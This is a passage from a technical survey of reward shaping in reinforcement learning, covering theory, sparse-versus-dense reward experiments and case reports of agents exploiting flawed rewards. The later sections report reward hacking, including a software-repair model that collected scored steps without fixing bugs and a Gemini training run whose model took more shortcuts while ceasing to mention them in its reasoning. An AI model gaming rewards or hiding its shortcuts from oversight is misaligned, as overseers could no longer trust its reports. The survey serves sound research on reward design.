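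The price is bias: the best policy for the shortened task may not be the best for the original one. Cheng and colleagues split a policy's shortfall in the original task exactly into two parts. One comes from imperfect learning of the shortened task, and tends to shrink as the horizon gets shorter. The other is the bias. If the guess is within ε of the optimal value in every state, after adding a constant if necessary, then

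bias ≤ ε(1 − λγ)² / (1 − γ)²

A perfect guess gives no bias for any λ. For γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, the limit on the bias is about 119ε. The proof assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed 100. The limit is therefore informative only if the guess is accurate to within about 0.84 everywhere. The bias in a particular task may be far smaller than the limit.

The guess's accuracy matters less than whether it has the right trend. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of ten states where the best policy always goes right. Halving the discount factor without a guess produced a short-sighted policy that went the wrong way. Using the values of a completely random policy as the guess restored the optimal policy, because those values had the same trend as the optimal ones. The short-sighted policy collected more reward than the random one from the starting state, but using its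 values as the guess did not restore the optimal policy at the same λ. Cheng and colleagues raise λ towards 1 during training, so that the influence of a bad guess eventually disappears.

### States the learner can ignore

Without prior knowledge, even the best general exploration methods have to visit every state at least once in the worst case. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* gives conditions under which a guess at the optimal values makes this unnecessary. The task has a finite set of states, a fixed episode length of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. For every state, the designer supplies a guess Ṽ(s) and a factor β ≥ 1 such that the optimal value V*(s) is at most βṼ(s). In the simplest version, the guess also never exceeds the optimal value. With β = 1.5, the guess for a state with optimal value 12 can be anywhere from 8 to 12.

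The method modifies UCBVI, which estimates the environment's rules from counts of what has happened and gives each action an exploration bonus that shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of visits. The standard bonus has to allow for the largest possible return in H steps. The modified algorithm instead scales the bonus by the guessed values of the next states, so it explores less where those values are low. It also caps the estimated value of each state at βṼ(s). Both changes use the guess inside the learner rather than adding a term F to the reward, so the proof doesn't directly cover adding F to the reward function.

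The cap lets the learner discard actions. Suppose a junction is worth 20 and a wrong turn earns nothing immediately and leads to a state worth 12. With β = 1.5, the cap on that state lies between 12 and 18. After enough visits, the learner's estimate for the turn falls below 20, and it stops taking the turn. It also stops visiting all the states it can reach only through such turns, however many there are. If the wrong turn leads to a state worth 18, the cap may be as high as 27, which may be too high to rule out the turn.

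The bound concerns regret, the total amount by which the agent falls short of the optimal return over T episodes. Leaving out logarithms, its main term is

H · β · Ṽₘₐₓ · √(S′ · A · T)

where Ṽₘₐₓ is the largest guess, A is the number of actions, and S′ counts only the states that the learner cannot rule out. A second term covers the cost of ruling out the others and grows only logarithmically with T. It gets larger as the difference between the good action and the capped value of the bad one gets smaller. In a standard analysis, the main term contains H² instead of HβṼₘₐₓ and all the states instead of S′. If the guess rules out half a maze, the main term implies that about half as many episodes are enough to reach a given average shortfall.

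This would help little in the corridor, because one wrong step reduces the return only slightly. At γ = 0.99, the values of the two moves at cell 0 differ by only about 1%, so by the same reasoning the guess would have to be accurate to about 1% to guarantee that the learner discards the worse move. In the paper's simulations, shaping similarly helped much more when the agent started in the middle of a double corridor, where one whole side was irrelevant, than in a single corridor with no side to exclude. The researchers made their guesses by multiplying the true optimal values by random factors, but a designer would not have those values.

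### Computing a reward that is quick to learn from

A designer who already knows the desired policy can also compute rewards that teach it quickly. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) first sampled about 10 million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava. The desired policy was optimal under 5,000 of them, but the speed at which Q-learning learned it varied widely among those 5,000. Learning was usually faster when the policy remained optimal at a much lower discount factor. Sowerby and colleagues call the lowest such factor the subjective discount.

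They then used a linear programme, a standard method for finding the best numbers under a set of linear constraints. It chooses a reward between −1 and 1 for each feature of the states, and maximises δ in the condition

value of the desired action ≥ value of any other action + δ

for every state, at both the environment's real discount factor and a lower one. The quantity δ is the action gap, and a large one makes the right choice easier to distinguish from the rest. The researchers looked for the lowest second discount factor that still left a gap of at least 0.01. On the lava grid, the computed rewards led to 88,364 correct choices in 100,000 steps, against 83,666 with the grid's original rewards.

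In a corridor of 60 states with γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 at the goal gave an action gap of only 0.0024, while a penalty of 1 per step gave 0.0485. Q-learning was faster with the penalty, as Koenig and Simmons's analysis predicts. Adding an intermediate reward of −0.7 at every third state, with −1 at the states between, made the agent learn more slowly than a plain step penalty and a goal reward did. The agent learned faster when the programme made the intermediate rewards rise towards the goal.

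Sowerby and colleagues also let the programme set a separate reward for every state. The rewards it produced rose in short, jagged runs and stayed negative until the goal, so that no intermediate state was more attractive than finishing. This lowered the subjective discount to 0.21. Another fully dense reward function, which they chose for its tiny action gap, performed much worse, although the desired policy was optimal under both. The lowest subjective discount didn't always give the best learning, since on the lava grid an intermediate value worked best.

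### Large state spaces and unknown values

Most of these results rely on a table with an entry for every state. A robot arm with seven joints, each recorded as one of 100 positions, has 10¹⁴ states, not counting speeds or objects. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) note in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* that tables need impractical amounts of memory in all but very small environments. Practitioners therefore use neural networks or other approximations that generalize from each state to similar ones. This may greatly reduce the experience needed, but it removes the usual guarantee that each full update of the values reduces their error.

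The harder requirement to meet is knowing the solution in advance. Sowerby and colleagues' programme requires the desired policy and the rules of the environment, and the expert in Devidze's teacher-driven methods already has the optimal policy and its values. Cheng and colleagues require less, since they can fit a guess to the returns of earlier, imperfect policies, but someone first has to collect data from those policies that covers the states a good policy would visit.

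In some newer work, the agent chooses its own intermediate goals instead of receiving a shaping reward. *DISCOVER* (2025) selects goals in the direction of the target task and proves a bound on the time until the target is within reach. The bound depends on the agent's initial distance from the target, not on the size of the task space, so it has the same advantage as Laud and DeJong's bound, provided the agent can tell which goals lie in the right direction.

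## Experiments that compare sparse and dense rewards

The proofs about speed do not show whether shaping helps a neural network on a hard task. To find out, researchers train the same learner on the same task several times and change only the reward. They then measure how quickly the agent learns, how well its final policy scores on the task metric, and how well that policy performs in settings that differ from training. A dense reward can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another, so two experiments that seem to conflict may have measured different outcomes.

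### Faster learning but slower arms

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) reported an influential result against shaping. Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to move objects to a goal position. The sparse reward depended only on whether the object was at the goal, so they made learning possible by relabelling goals. If the arm pushed a puck to the wrong place, the program stored the attempt a second time as if that place had been the goal, so the failed attempt also gave the agent an example of success. Agents with relabelled goals and the sparse reward did better than agents with rewards based on the object's distance from the goal. The researchers suggested that distance differs too much from the actual condition for success, and that an agent that loses reward for pushing an object the wrong way may learn not to touch it.

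Relabelling gives the agent many successes to learn from, so this result doesn't show how a sparse reward performs without such help. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, tested that case. Their simulated arm has two joints and has to bring its fingertip to a target quickly and keep it there. They compared three rewards:

| Reward | Paid at each step | End of the episode |
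|---|---|---|
| Guiding | 1 inside the target, otherwise minus the distance to it | After 1,000 steps |
| Contact | 1 inside the target, otherwise 0 | After 1,000 steps |
| Step penalty | −1 | When the fingertip reaches the target and is almost at rest |

The researchers trained 30 agents with each reward, using the same algorithm and settings, on one version of the task with a large target and one with a small target. Agents learned fastest with the guiding reward. Agents trained with the step penalty learned slowly and erratically but ended with the best policies. Over 500 test episodes per policy, these agents reached the large target about three times as fast as the others and the small target about twice as fast, and they stayed on the target longer.

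With the small target, the policies trained on the step penalty collected more guiding reward than the policies trained on the guiding reward itself. A specification error cannot explain this, because no policy could collect more guiding reward than one that fully maximised it. Training on the guiding reward must have led the learner to settle on a policy that was poor even when measured by that reward.

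The step penalty produced clearly better policies than the contact reward, although the two favour nearly the same behaviour. Subtracting 1 from every contact reward gives −1 outside the target and 0 inside it, which matches the step penalty for an agent that stays on the target once it arrives. Subtracting a constant doesn't change which policy is best when all episodes have the same length. However, the rules for ending an episode also differed. Only the agents with the step penalty had to come almost to rest, and when they ran out of time, they restarted from a new position with the same target. The experiment compares three complete versions of the task, so the better final policies may be due as much to the ending rules as to the rewards.

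Vasan and colleagues repeated the comparison on two real robot arms that learned from camera images. The guiding reward was for keeping the target large and central in the image. Policies trained with the step penalty again reached the target sooner, though only marginally, and stayed there longer.

### Paying for good posture or for better posture

The true reward for a running robot is often dense already, but the designer still has to decide which extra terms to add and in what form. Jeon, Heim and colleagues studied this choice in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), using a simulated humanoid that had to follow speed and turning commands. The basic reward rose when the robot followed the commands and fell for failures, high motor forces and jerky movements. The researchers then added bonuses for an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 metres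 and well-aligned legs. The direct version gave the robot a bonus at every step for good posture, while the potential-based version gave a bonus only when its posture improved and subtracted reward when it got worse.

They trained ten policies with potential-based bonuses, ten with direct bonuses and ten without shaping, and compared all 30 on the basic reward alone. Neither the speed of learning nor the final score differed much. The potential-based runs finished slightly higher and were more consistent, with a variance of 0.95 between runs, against 1.91 with direct bonuses and 2.03 without shaping. The policies trained without shaping ran with their legs turned inward and often failed in fast turns. Both kinds of bonus corrected this, which is a stronger reason to use shaping than the differences in score.

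The two methods differed most clearly when the researchers varied the weight of each bonus from a tenth to ten times its normal value. The potential-based policies scored about the same throughout. With large direct bonuses, the robot lost much of its basic reward. The bonus for an upright torso did the most harm, since a runner has to lean and sway. Even at the normal weights, the direct bonus influenced posture more. The robot trained with it ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, close to the designer's guess of 0.60, while the robot with potential-based shaping ran at 0.639 metres.

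Part of this robustness follows from a change Jeon and colleagues made to the formula. They found that learning was unstable with the discount factor in the shaping term, so they left it out, although the learner itself still used γ = 0.99. The term without the discount factor splits into two parts:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracketed term is exact potential-based shaping, which cannot change the optimal policy. The remaining term is a direct bonus at 1% of its usual weight. At ten times the weight, it is 10% of the usual direct bonus, so the potential-based version could distort the task much less than the direct bonus at any setting in the test.

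### Subtask rewards and shaping that fades

Many robot tasks consist of several subtasks, such as putting first one object in a box and then another. A designer can reward only the finished task, each completed subtask, or progress throughout. In *AtomicRL*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared these three options on ten long simulated tasks. Their policy, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements, had already learned from a small set of demonstrations. A second network estimated how far the current subtask had progressed.

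The researchers trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, and with their own method. In PPO, a failure at the fourth subtask also counts against the actions that completed the first three correctly. Their method multiplies the effect of such a failure on earlier subtasks by 0.3. The table shows success rates over 50 trials of each task.

| Reward | PPO | Zhang and colleagues' method |
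|---|---|---|
| Finished task only | 78.2% | 87.8% |
| Each completed subtask | 80.2% | 89.4% |
| Progress throughout | 81.8% | 89.0% |
| Progress, with shaping gradually reduced | – | 89.6% |

With PPO, denser rewards gave higher scores. With the new method, subtask rewards beat the denser progress rewards, but only by 0.4 percentage points, or two trials out of 500. Chance alone gives each of these scores a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the order of the last three rows is uncertain. Changing the learning method added 9.6 points with the sparsest reward, whereas changing from the sparsest to the densest reward added only 3.6 points under PPO and 1.2 under the new method. Dense rewards seem to have partly compensated for poor credit assignment, so they helped less once the method assigned credit better.

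Zhang and colleagues argue that progress rewards are most useful while the agent rarely succeeds, and that later they may dilute the signal from success and draw the agent towards local gains. They therefore reduce the weight of the shaping reward linearly during training. If the weight starts falling at the 50th update and reaches zero at the 150th, for example, it is half its initial value at the 100th.

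Reducing the weight here also addresses a technical problem. Zhang and colleagues' shaping reward has the potential-based form but is zero on the last move, so an agent that fails near the end keeps the reward it received for progress. This leftover reward shrinks towards zero with the weight. In the experiment, though, the gradual reduction raised success only from 89.0% to 89.6%, a difference of three trials out of 500, which is too small to show that it helps.

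Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DenseReward*, kept the weight of a learned progress score constant. They trained a model to estimate progress at each moment, as a number between 0 and 1, from recent camera images and an instruction. On a real robot arm, they compared a penalty of 1 per step with the same penalty plus this score. The arm started from a policy that rarely succeeded and trained on only about 20 attempts at stacking cups and 10 at putting a ball in a basket. Adding the score raised success from 60% to 80% on the cups and from 40% to 70% on the ball, which the researchers describe as an unseen object.

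Each of those percentages comes from ten trials. Across the two tasks, the policies succeeded in 15 of 20 trials with the progress score and 10 of 20 without it. If the policies were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five. For the simulated tests, which had 500 trials each, Fang and colleagues describe the result as "competitive or improved" compared with the sparse reward.

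The progress score was also less accurate on recordings of real robots, with an average error of 0.26, compared with 0.08 or less in the simulated data. Keeping the weight constant can also weaken the robot's incentive to finish. If the score is 0.9 for an almost finished task, the penalty for waiting there is only 0.1 per step instead of 1. This may not matter after ten or twenty attempts, but in a longer training run the robot has more time to learn to wait.

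### When every attempt fails

Sparse rewards cause a particular problem in a common way of training language models to act as agents, for instance by running commands on a computer. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times, and the program scores each attempt against the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes choices more likely if they come from attempts with a positive advantage and less likely if the advantage is negative. Suppose success earns 1 and failure 0. If one attempt out of 16 succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9 and that of each failure is about −0.26. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

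When each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains no success with probability (1 − p)^G. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a 5% success rate wastes 66% of groups of 8 and 44% of groups of 16. The real figure is usually higher because some tasks are harder than others. If the model succeeds 10% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest, its average is still 5%, but 59% of the groups of 16 contain no success.

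Discarding groups with no successes and trying other tasks keeps each training update informative, but generating the failed attempts still uses compute. In a group with one success, an attempt that nearly succeeded gets the same negative advantage as one that went wrong immediately. Both problems are reasons to give partial credit.

### Rewards for the steps of a language model

One way to give partial credit is to train a second model to judge each step of an attempt. DeepSeek tried this for its reasoning model R1 but dropped it, and explained why in its 2025 report. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labelling may be unreliable and human labelling is too slow to do at scale. A learned judge is also prone to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing and complicates the process. DeepSeek found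 such judges useful for ranking finished answers, but not useful enough during reinforcement learning to justify the extra computing. This is one company's experience, not a controlled comparison.

Hu and colleagues later obtained better results with step-by-step rewards by constructing tasks in which a program can check each stage without a learned judge. In one task, the agent has to turn six months of messy sales records into a clean database. A program generates the correct data, then adds known errors to create the messy files. After every turn, it compares the agent's files with the correct ones and calculates a progress score Φ between 0 and 1. A later stage earns credit only to the extent that the stages it depends on are correct, so totals calculated from a wrong table earn nothing.

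On each turn, the agent receives 0.25 times the change in its progress score, Φ, plus 1 at the end if it submits a correct solution. The per-turn rewards add up to 0.25 times the final progress score, so a failed attempt that got further earns more. To see how much this helps, the researchers collected 24 groups of eight attempts at versions of the database task. None of the 192 attempts earned the reward for success, so a sparse reward would have provided no learning signal in any group, but the progress scores differed within all 24. One attempt produced a complete database but reached its text limit before submitting it.

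Hu and colleagues state that this reward is not policy-invariant. Exact potential-based shaping would subtract the progress reward at the end of each attempt, so all the failures in a group would again receive the same reward. Keeping the progress reward means that training can favour a less successful policy. Suppose policy A succeeds 20% of the time and makes no progress when it fails. Its average reward is 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.25. Policy B succeeds only 10% of the time, but its failures end 90% complete, so it averages 0.1 × 1.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.9, or about 0.33. The researchers prove that with a weight of 0.25, a less successful policy can have a higher average reward only if the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

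In the paper's most informative test of reward density, Hu and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) on the same tasks with the progress reward and, as a sparse control, without it. They then tested both versions on 18 computing and mathematics tasks.

| Training | Average score, from 0 to 1 | Tasks solved at least once in five attempts | Computing per update |
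|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 1 of 18 | – |
| Success only | 0.25 | 1 of 18 | 16.7 GPU-hours |
| Success and progress | 0.29 | 2 of 18 | 9.0 GPU-hours |

Training on success alone produced no measurable improvement. With the progress reward, the average score rose slightly and the agent solved one more task, but this is weak evidence because the comparison lists only one random seed. The difference in computing was more substantial. The sparse version needed nearly twice as much computing per update, because the training program in both versions discards groups without differences in reward and generates replacements. Another variant rewarded the level of Φ on every turn instead of its change. It also averaged 0.29, but more of its attempts reached the text limit before the agent submitted anything, since the agent could keep collecting reward for progress it had already made.

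### Partial credit and unfamiliar tasks

A reward can also give partial credit without scoring any intermediate steps. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained language models to plan trips by searching for flights, hotels and restaurants. A plan succeeds only if it meets every commonsense rule, such as not repeating a restaurant, and every demand from the user, such as a budget. The rewards in this experiment differ in how finely they distinguish between plans, but they all arrive after the plan is finished, so none is dense in the sense of giving feedback at most steps.

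The reward that Wu and colleagues call dense is the sum of the share of commonsense rules met, the share of the user's demands met, and one point each for meeting all the rules, meeting all the demands and full success. The semi-sparse reward includes only the three points, and the sparse reward only the point for full success. Training with the staged reward makes two passes through the data on the dense reward, then two on the semi-sparse reward and one on the sparse reward.

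The researchers first trained models of three sizes on 1,198 successful examples. They then applied GRPO with groups of eight attempts and the same 1,000 training requests for every reward. The first three numerical columns show the percentage of successful plans on 1,000 test requests. The last three show the average accuracy on seven sets of factual questions, which the models had to answer with an unfamiliar tool, a Wikipedia search engine. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

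| Reward | Travel, 1.5 | Travel, 3 | Travel, 7 | Questions, 1.5 | Questions, 3 | Questions, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 | 11.5 | 30.7 | 41.9 |
| Dense | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 | 24.3 | 31.6 | 36.7 |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 | 25.6 | 34.2 | 42.9 |
| Sparse | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 | 21.8 | 31.6 | 38.7 |
| Staged | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 | 16.9 | 35.0 | 41.1 |

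Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need staged guidance and that larger ones do better with a simple dense reward. The two smaller models got their best travel scores with the staged reward and, according to the training curves, learned faster with it, while the largest model got its worst score. However, the sparse reward was never more than 3.3 points behind the best one. The standard error from testing on 1,000 requests is about 1.5 points, and the paper gives only one score for each combination of model and reward, so differences between repeated training runs could account for much of the ordering.

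On the unfamiliar questions, the ranking changed. The dense reward produced the best travel planner among the largest models, but it reduced that model's accuracy on the questions from 41.9% to 36.7%. Wu and colleagues attribute the loss to overly dense, task-specific rewards, which make the model fit the format of the travel task too closely. Density cannot be the whole explanation, because the sparse reward also reduced accuracy, to 38.7%, while the denser semi-sparse reward raised it slightly. For the smallest model, the staged reward gave the best travel plans but the least accurate answers. A designer who chose a reward by its travel score alone could therefore unknowingly pick one of the worst for other uses.

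Hu and colleagues also tested for transfer, with more encouraging results. After training with progress rewards, a model with 27 billion parameters succeeded in 10% of its attempts at 18 difficult tasks from another benchmark, up from 4%, and in 14% at an overlapping set of 22 tasks, up from 9%. But they compared it only with the model before this training, and not with a model of the same size trained with sparse rewards, so the improvement could come from the training tasks rather than the density of the reward.

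### What could reconcile the results

How often the agent succeeds before training probably explains part of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues' models already succeeded on 7% to 20% of requests before reinforcement learning, so even the sparse reward differed between attempts in many groups. Partial credit could add much more in Hu and colleagues' work, where an untrained model with 27 billion parameters solved only about 3% of the training tasks, and even the trained model never earned the reward for success on the database task.

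A designer may also be able to make a sparse reward usable by changing the tasks. Wu and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model on different selections of 1,000 requests, always with the staged reward. It reached 25.9% success when trained on hard requests only and 49.9% when trained on a mixture of easy, medium and hard ones. That 24-point gap is far larger than the gaps between rewards for the same model. The easy requests gave the agent successes to learn from, and it could apply some of what it learned to the harder ones.

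The result of a comparison also depends on how long the agents train. Vasan and colleagues' agents learned faster with the guiding reward, so it would have looked better in a test early in training, although the step penalty gave better results in the end. The early result may be the relevant one for someone who can run only twenty attempts on a real robot. A manufacturer that trains a policy once and then runs it for years would care more about the final policy.

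The experiments also used dense rewards of very different quality. Rewards based on distance to the goal or an upright torso rely on guesses about what leads to success, and a capable policy sometimes has to act against those guesses. Hu and colleagues' progress score compares the agent's work with a known correct answer, so it is harder to raise without doing part of the task. It can still favour the wrong policy, as the example of policies A and B shows, but only when the two policies' success rates are fairly close. Such an answer is unavailable for most tasks outside a simulator, which limits how far these results extend to other dense rewards.

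Vasan and colleagues propose a test that a designer can run before adding shaping. They let the untrained policy move at random for 20,000 steps and count how often it reaches the goal. In simulation, agents learned better when this count was higher, and the researchers adopted ten arrivals as a rough minimum for real robots. The count depends partly on the time limit, since a robot that wanders into an unhelpful position stays there until the next restart. One arm reached its target 13 times on average with a 6-second limit, but about 8 times with a 30-second limit. The researchers chose limits that gave more than ten arrivals on each of four robots, and all four learned their tasks from camera images with a penalty of 1 per step as their only reward.

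## Case reports of shaping rewards that taught the wrong behaviour

Case reports can show why a reward worked badly, which an average score may not. In these reports, someone trained an agent, saw it do something odd and traced the behaviour to a particular term in the reward. They don't show how common such errors are, since researchers are more likely to write up an agent that rides in circles than one that learned as planned. But the errors may be widespread. In an audit titled *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues found flaws in nearly every driving reward they checked.

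### Rewards that an agent can collect repeatedly

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent that had to keep a simulated bicycle upright while steering it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away. It ended up circling the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

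If the goal is far away, one lap of a circle with a 30-metre radius takes the bicycle about 60 metres closer and then 60 metres back. The agent received reward on the first half of the lap and lost nothing on the second. Circling at a certain radius also keeps a bicycle very stable, which helped the agent balance. The fix is to penalise moving away as much as approaching is rewarded, which a potential based on distance does automatically.

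Harutyunyan and colleagues built a grid as a simplified bicycle task, and their results suggest how such a loop develops. They made 50 training runs of 100 episodes each, and an episode ended at the goal or after 10,000 steps. Agents with the plain bonus for moving right or down got worse as training went on, because they had to discover the loop before they could exploit it. A short trial would therefore have made the bonus look better than it was.

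*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* describes a similar case, in which a soccer-playing robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate. Each new contact earned the reward again, so the robot gained by repeatedly touching and releasing the ball. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the problem as an agent toggling between two states. As with the bicycle, the fix is to make the robot lose as much reward for each release as it earns for each touch.

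A simulated striker in RoboCup, a robot soccer competition, failed in a similar-looking way but for a different reason. In *Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills* (2016), the striker received small rewards for dribbling from far out and for moving to the ball, and a penalty at every step because its team was losing. An ordinary learner dribbled for a while, then stood on the ball and collected the small rewards, scoring 1.7 goals on average. A second learner, which kept searching for more reward until its average reward passed a set threshold, scored 74.

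The first learner's average reward was −0.3, well below the threshold, while the second's was well above it. Standing on the ball was therefore a poor way to earn reward, even under the reward function as written. The small rewards had drawn the ordinary learner into a habit it never abandoned, and the researchers fixed this by changing the learner rather than the reward. In the bicycle case the reward had to change, because a better learner would only have found a circle that earned more reward.

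### A boat race without a reward for finishing

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a computer game in which players race boats but score by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark because it assumed the score would reflect how well an agent raced. The agent found an isolated lagoon and turned in a wide circle there, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% higher than human players.

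DeepMind (2020) treats the reward for the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not derived from a potential function. That explanation would fit if the designers had rewarded finishing the race and added the targets as guidance. But OpenAI trained its agent on the game's score, which the researchers had assumed was a fair measure of the task. The error was therefore in the reward they took to be the true one, and adding potential-based shaping to the score would have left the agent with the same incentive to stay in the lagoon.

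Clark and Amodei therefore proposed other ways for the agent to learn the goal. It could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish. People could also rate its episodes, and Clark and Amodei thought very little feedback might have been enough. A third option was for the agent to infer a common-sense reward from many similar games. They considered this risky because an agent that had learned from games with a small penalty for leaving the road might be just as indifferent to leaving it in a setting where doing so is dangerous. They presented these ideas as research directions and reported no tests of them on the boat.

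### Stand-ins for a subgoal

Some rewards fail because they are based on something that usually accompanies a subgoal, and the agent finds a way to produce it without reaching the subgoal. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) describe a case in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. Their simulated arm, with six joints and three fingers, had 7.5 seconds to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm was very unlikely to do this by accident, so the researchers added rewards for intermediate stages such as grasping.

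The grasping reward was based on the height of the brick's underside. Height is easy to compute, and a brick that is off the table is normally in the gripper. But the agent flipped the brick over, which raised the underside to one brick's height above the table, and earned the reward without holding anything. Measuring the height of the brick's lowest point instead would close this loophole.

Popov and colleagues kept using shaping rewards but warned that designers must define them with great care. They also tried starting some training episodes from states that occur partway through successful attempts, which adds no term to the reward. With these starting states, the arm learned the full task in about 1 million steps, or less than an hour on 16 robots. Learning from the ordinary starting positions took up to ten times as long.

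*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, describes a 14-billion-parameter model that was learning to repair software. Whole groups of its attempts failed, which left it nothing to learn from, so the developers added points for editing a file, running the tests and producing a list of changes. Attempts then earned different scores and training could continue, but the model learned to take these steps without getting any better at fixing bugs.

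The guide attributes the problem to the choice of reward terms, not to shaping itself. A reward that gives credit only for correct intermediate results, like Hu and colleagues' progress score, would have been harder to earn through activity alone. The run might still have failed with such a reward, since the guide also raises the question of whether a model of that size could do the task at all.

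### Episodes that are worth cutting short

A penalty for every step encourages an agent to finish quickly, but it can also make failing early score higher than reaching the goal. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step, loses 5 more if it crashes, which ends the episode, and gains 10 for reaching a goal 20 steps away. Crashing on the first step scores −1 − 5 = −6 and walking to the goal scores −20 + 10 = −10, so the best policy is to crash immediately.

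The designer may not notice this in testing because the same rewards work well when the goal is close. Reaching a goal 10 steps away scores 0, and crashing becomes the better choice only when the goal is more than 16 steps away. Potential-based shaping doesn't help because it preserves the ranking that puts crashing first.

One repair is to raise the crash penalty, which must exceed 9 when the goal is 20 steps away. Another is to keep applying the step penalty for the steps that the robot skipped by crashing. The table compares the two repairs, without discounting, for episodes of at most 100 steps.

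| Behaviour | Original reward | Crash costs 20 | Skipped steps also charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash on the first step | −6 | −21 | −105 |
| Reach the goal in 20 steps | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Wander until time runs out | −100 | −100 | −100 |

Both repairs make reaching the goal the best policy, but they differ for a robot that has never found it. With the higher crash penalty, such a robot scores −21 if it crashes and −100 if it doesn't, so it learns to crash and then has little chance of finding the goal. If the skipped steps also count, crashing is the worst of the three outcomes, so the robot has a reason to keep moving. The higher penalty also stops working if the goal is more than 31 steps away.

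The earlier good results for step penalties come from tasks without this danger. In Vasan and colleagues' experiments, the arms could end an episode early only by reaching the target, and Koenig and Simmons's proofs exclude tasks where mistakes can be permanent.

The opposite error is to reward an agent too much for staying alive. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) collects entries to a competition in which agents controlled a simulated human skeleton with a prosthetic leg. One team found that its agents stood still because the competition's reward included too small a penalty for not moving. The team multiplied this penalty by 8, up to a maximum of 12. Since walking at the right speed earned 10 per step, standing still now earned about −2.

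The team also wanted the agent to bend its knees, keep its feet from crossing and face the way it was walking. It tried bonuses for good form, but the agent pursued them at the expense of walking, so the team used only penalties. An agent can't gain reward by repeating a cycle of penalised actions, but it may still gain by ending the episode early. The penalties could take the reward as low as −11 per step, so if a fall ends the episode, an agent that can't yet walk does better to fall at once. The team's cap of 9 on the added penalties limits this incentive but doesn't remove it.

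### A penalty applied to the wrong text

Language models often write out their reasoning before they give an answer. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered this reasoning as well. The model could therefore avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. The penalty was meant to discourage a behaviour rather than speed up learning, so it is not a shaping reward like those in the other cases, but it affects training in the same way.

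Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) states that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions that point to shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026) quotes these figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, an online discussion thread. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

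Google compared this with a similar run in which the process that assigned the penalty could no longer see the reasoning. The model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty had made it stop mentioning them in the first run. It is weaker evidence about how often the model took shortcuts, because the quoted comparison covers only mentions. The run was also small and did not contribute to any released model. Google fixed the problem by keeping the penalty away from the reasoning, and Dragan and Popa cite the episode to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes there.

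### Whether more capable agents exploit errors more

Each of these accounts describes one agent at one level of ability. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied agents' ability in four simulations, in which an agent controlled traffic, set restrictions in an epidemic, gave insulin to a diabetic patient or played the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine flawed rewards, called proxies, for these simulations. They trained each agent only on a proxy, then scored it on the true reward. The main experiment varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

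As the networks grew, the proxy reward generally rose, but in five of the nine cases the true reward fell. Pan and colleagues sort the proxies by the kind of mistake each contains.

| Mistake | What is wrong | Proxies | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The right aims have the wrong relative weights | 4 | 1 |
| Ontological | A different quantity stands in for the aim | 4 | 3 |
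| Scope | The measurement covers too small an area or time | 1 | 1 |

The crash example above is a case of misweighting, and the example of the brick's underside is an ontological error. Misweighting seems the least harmful of the three types of error, but nine proxies are too few to establish that.

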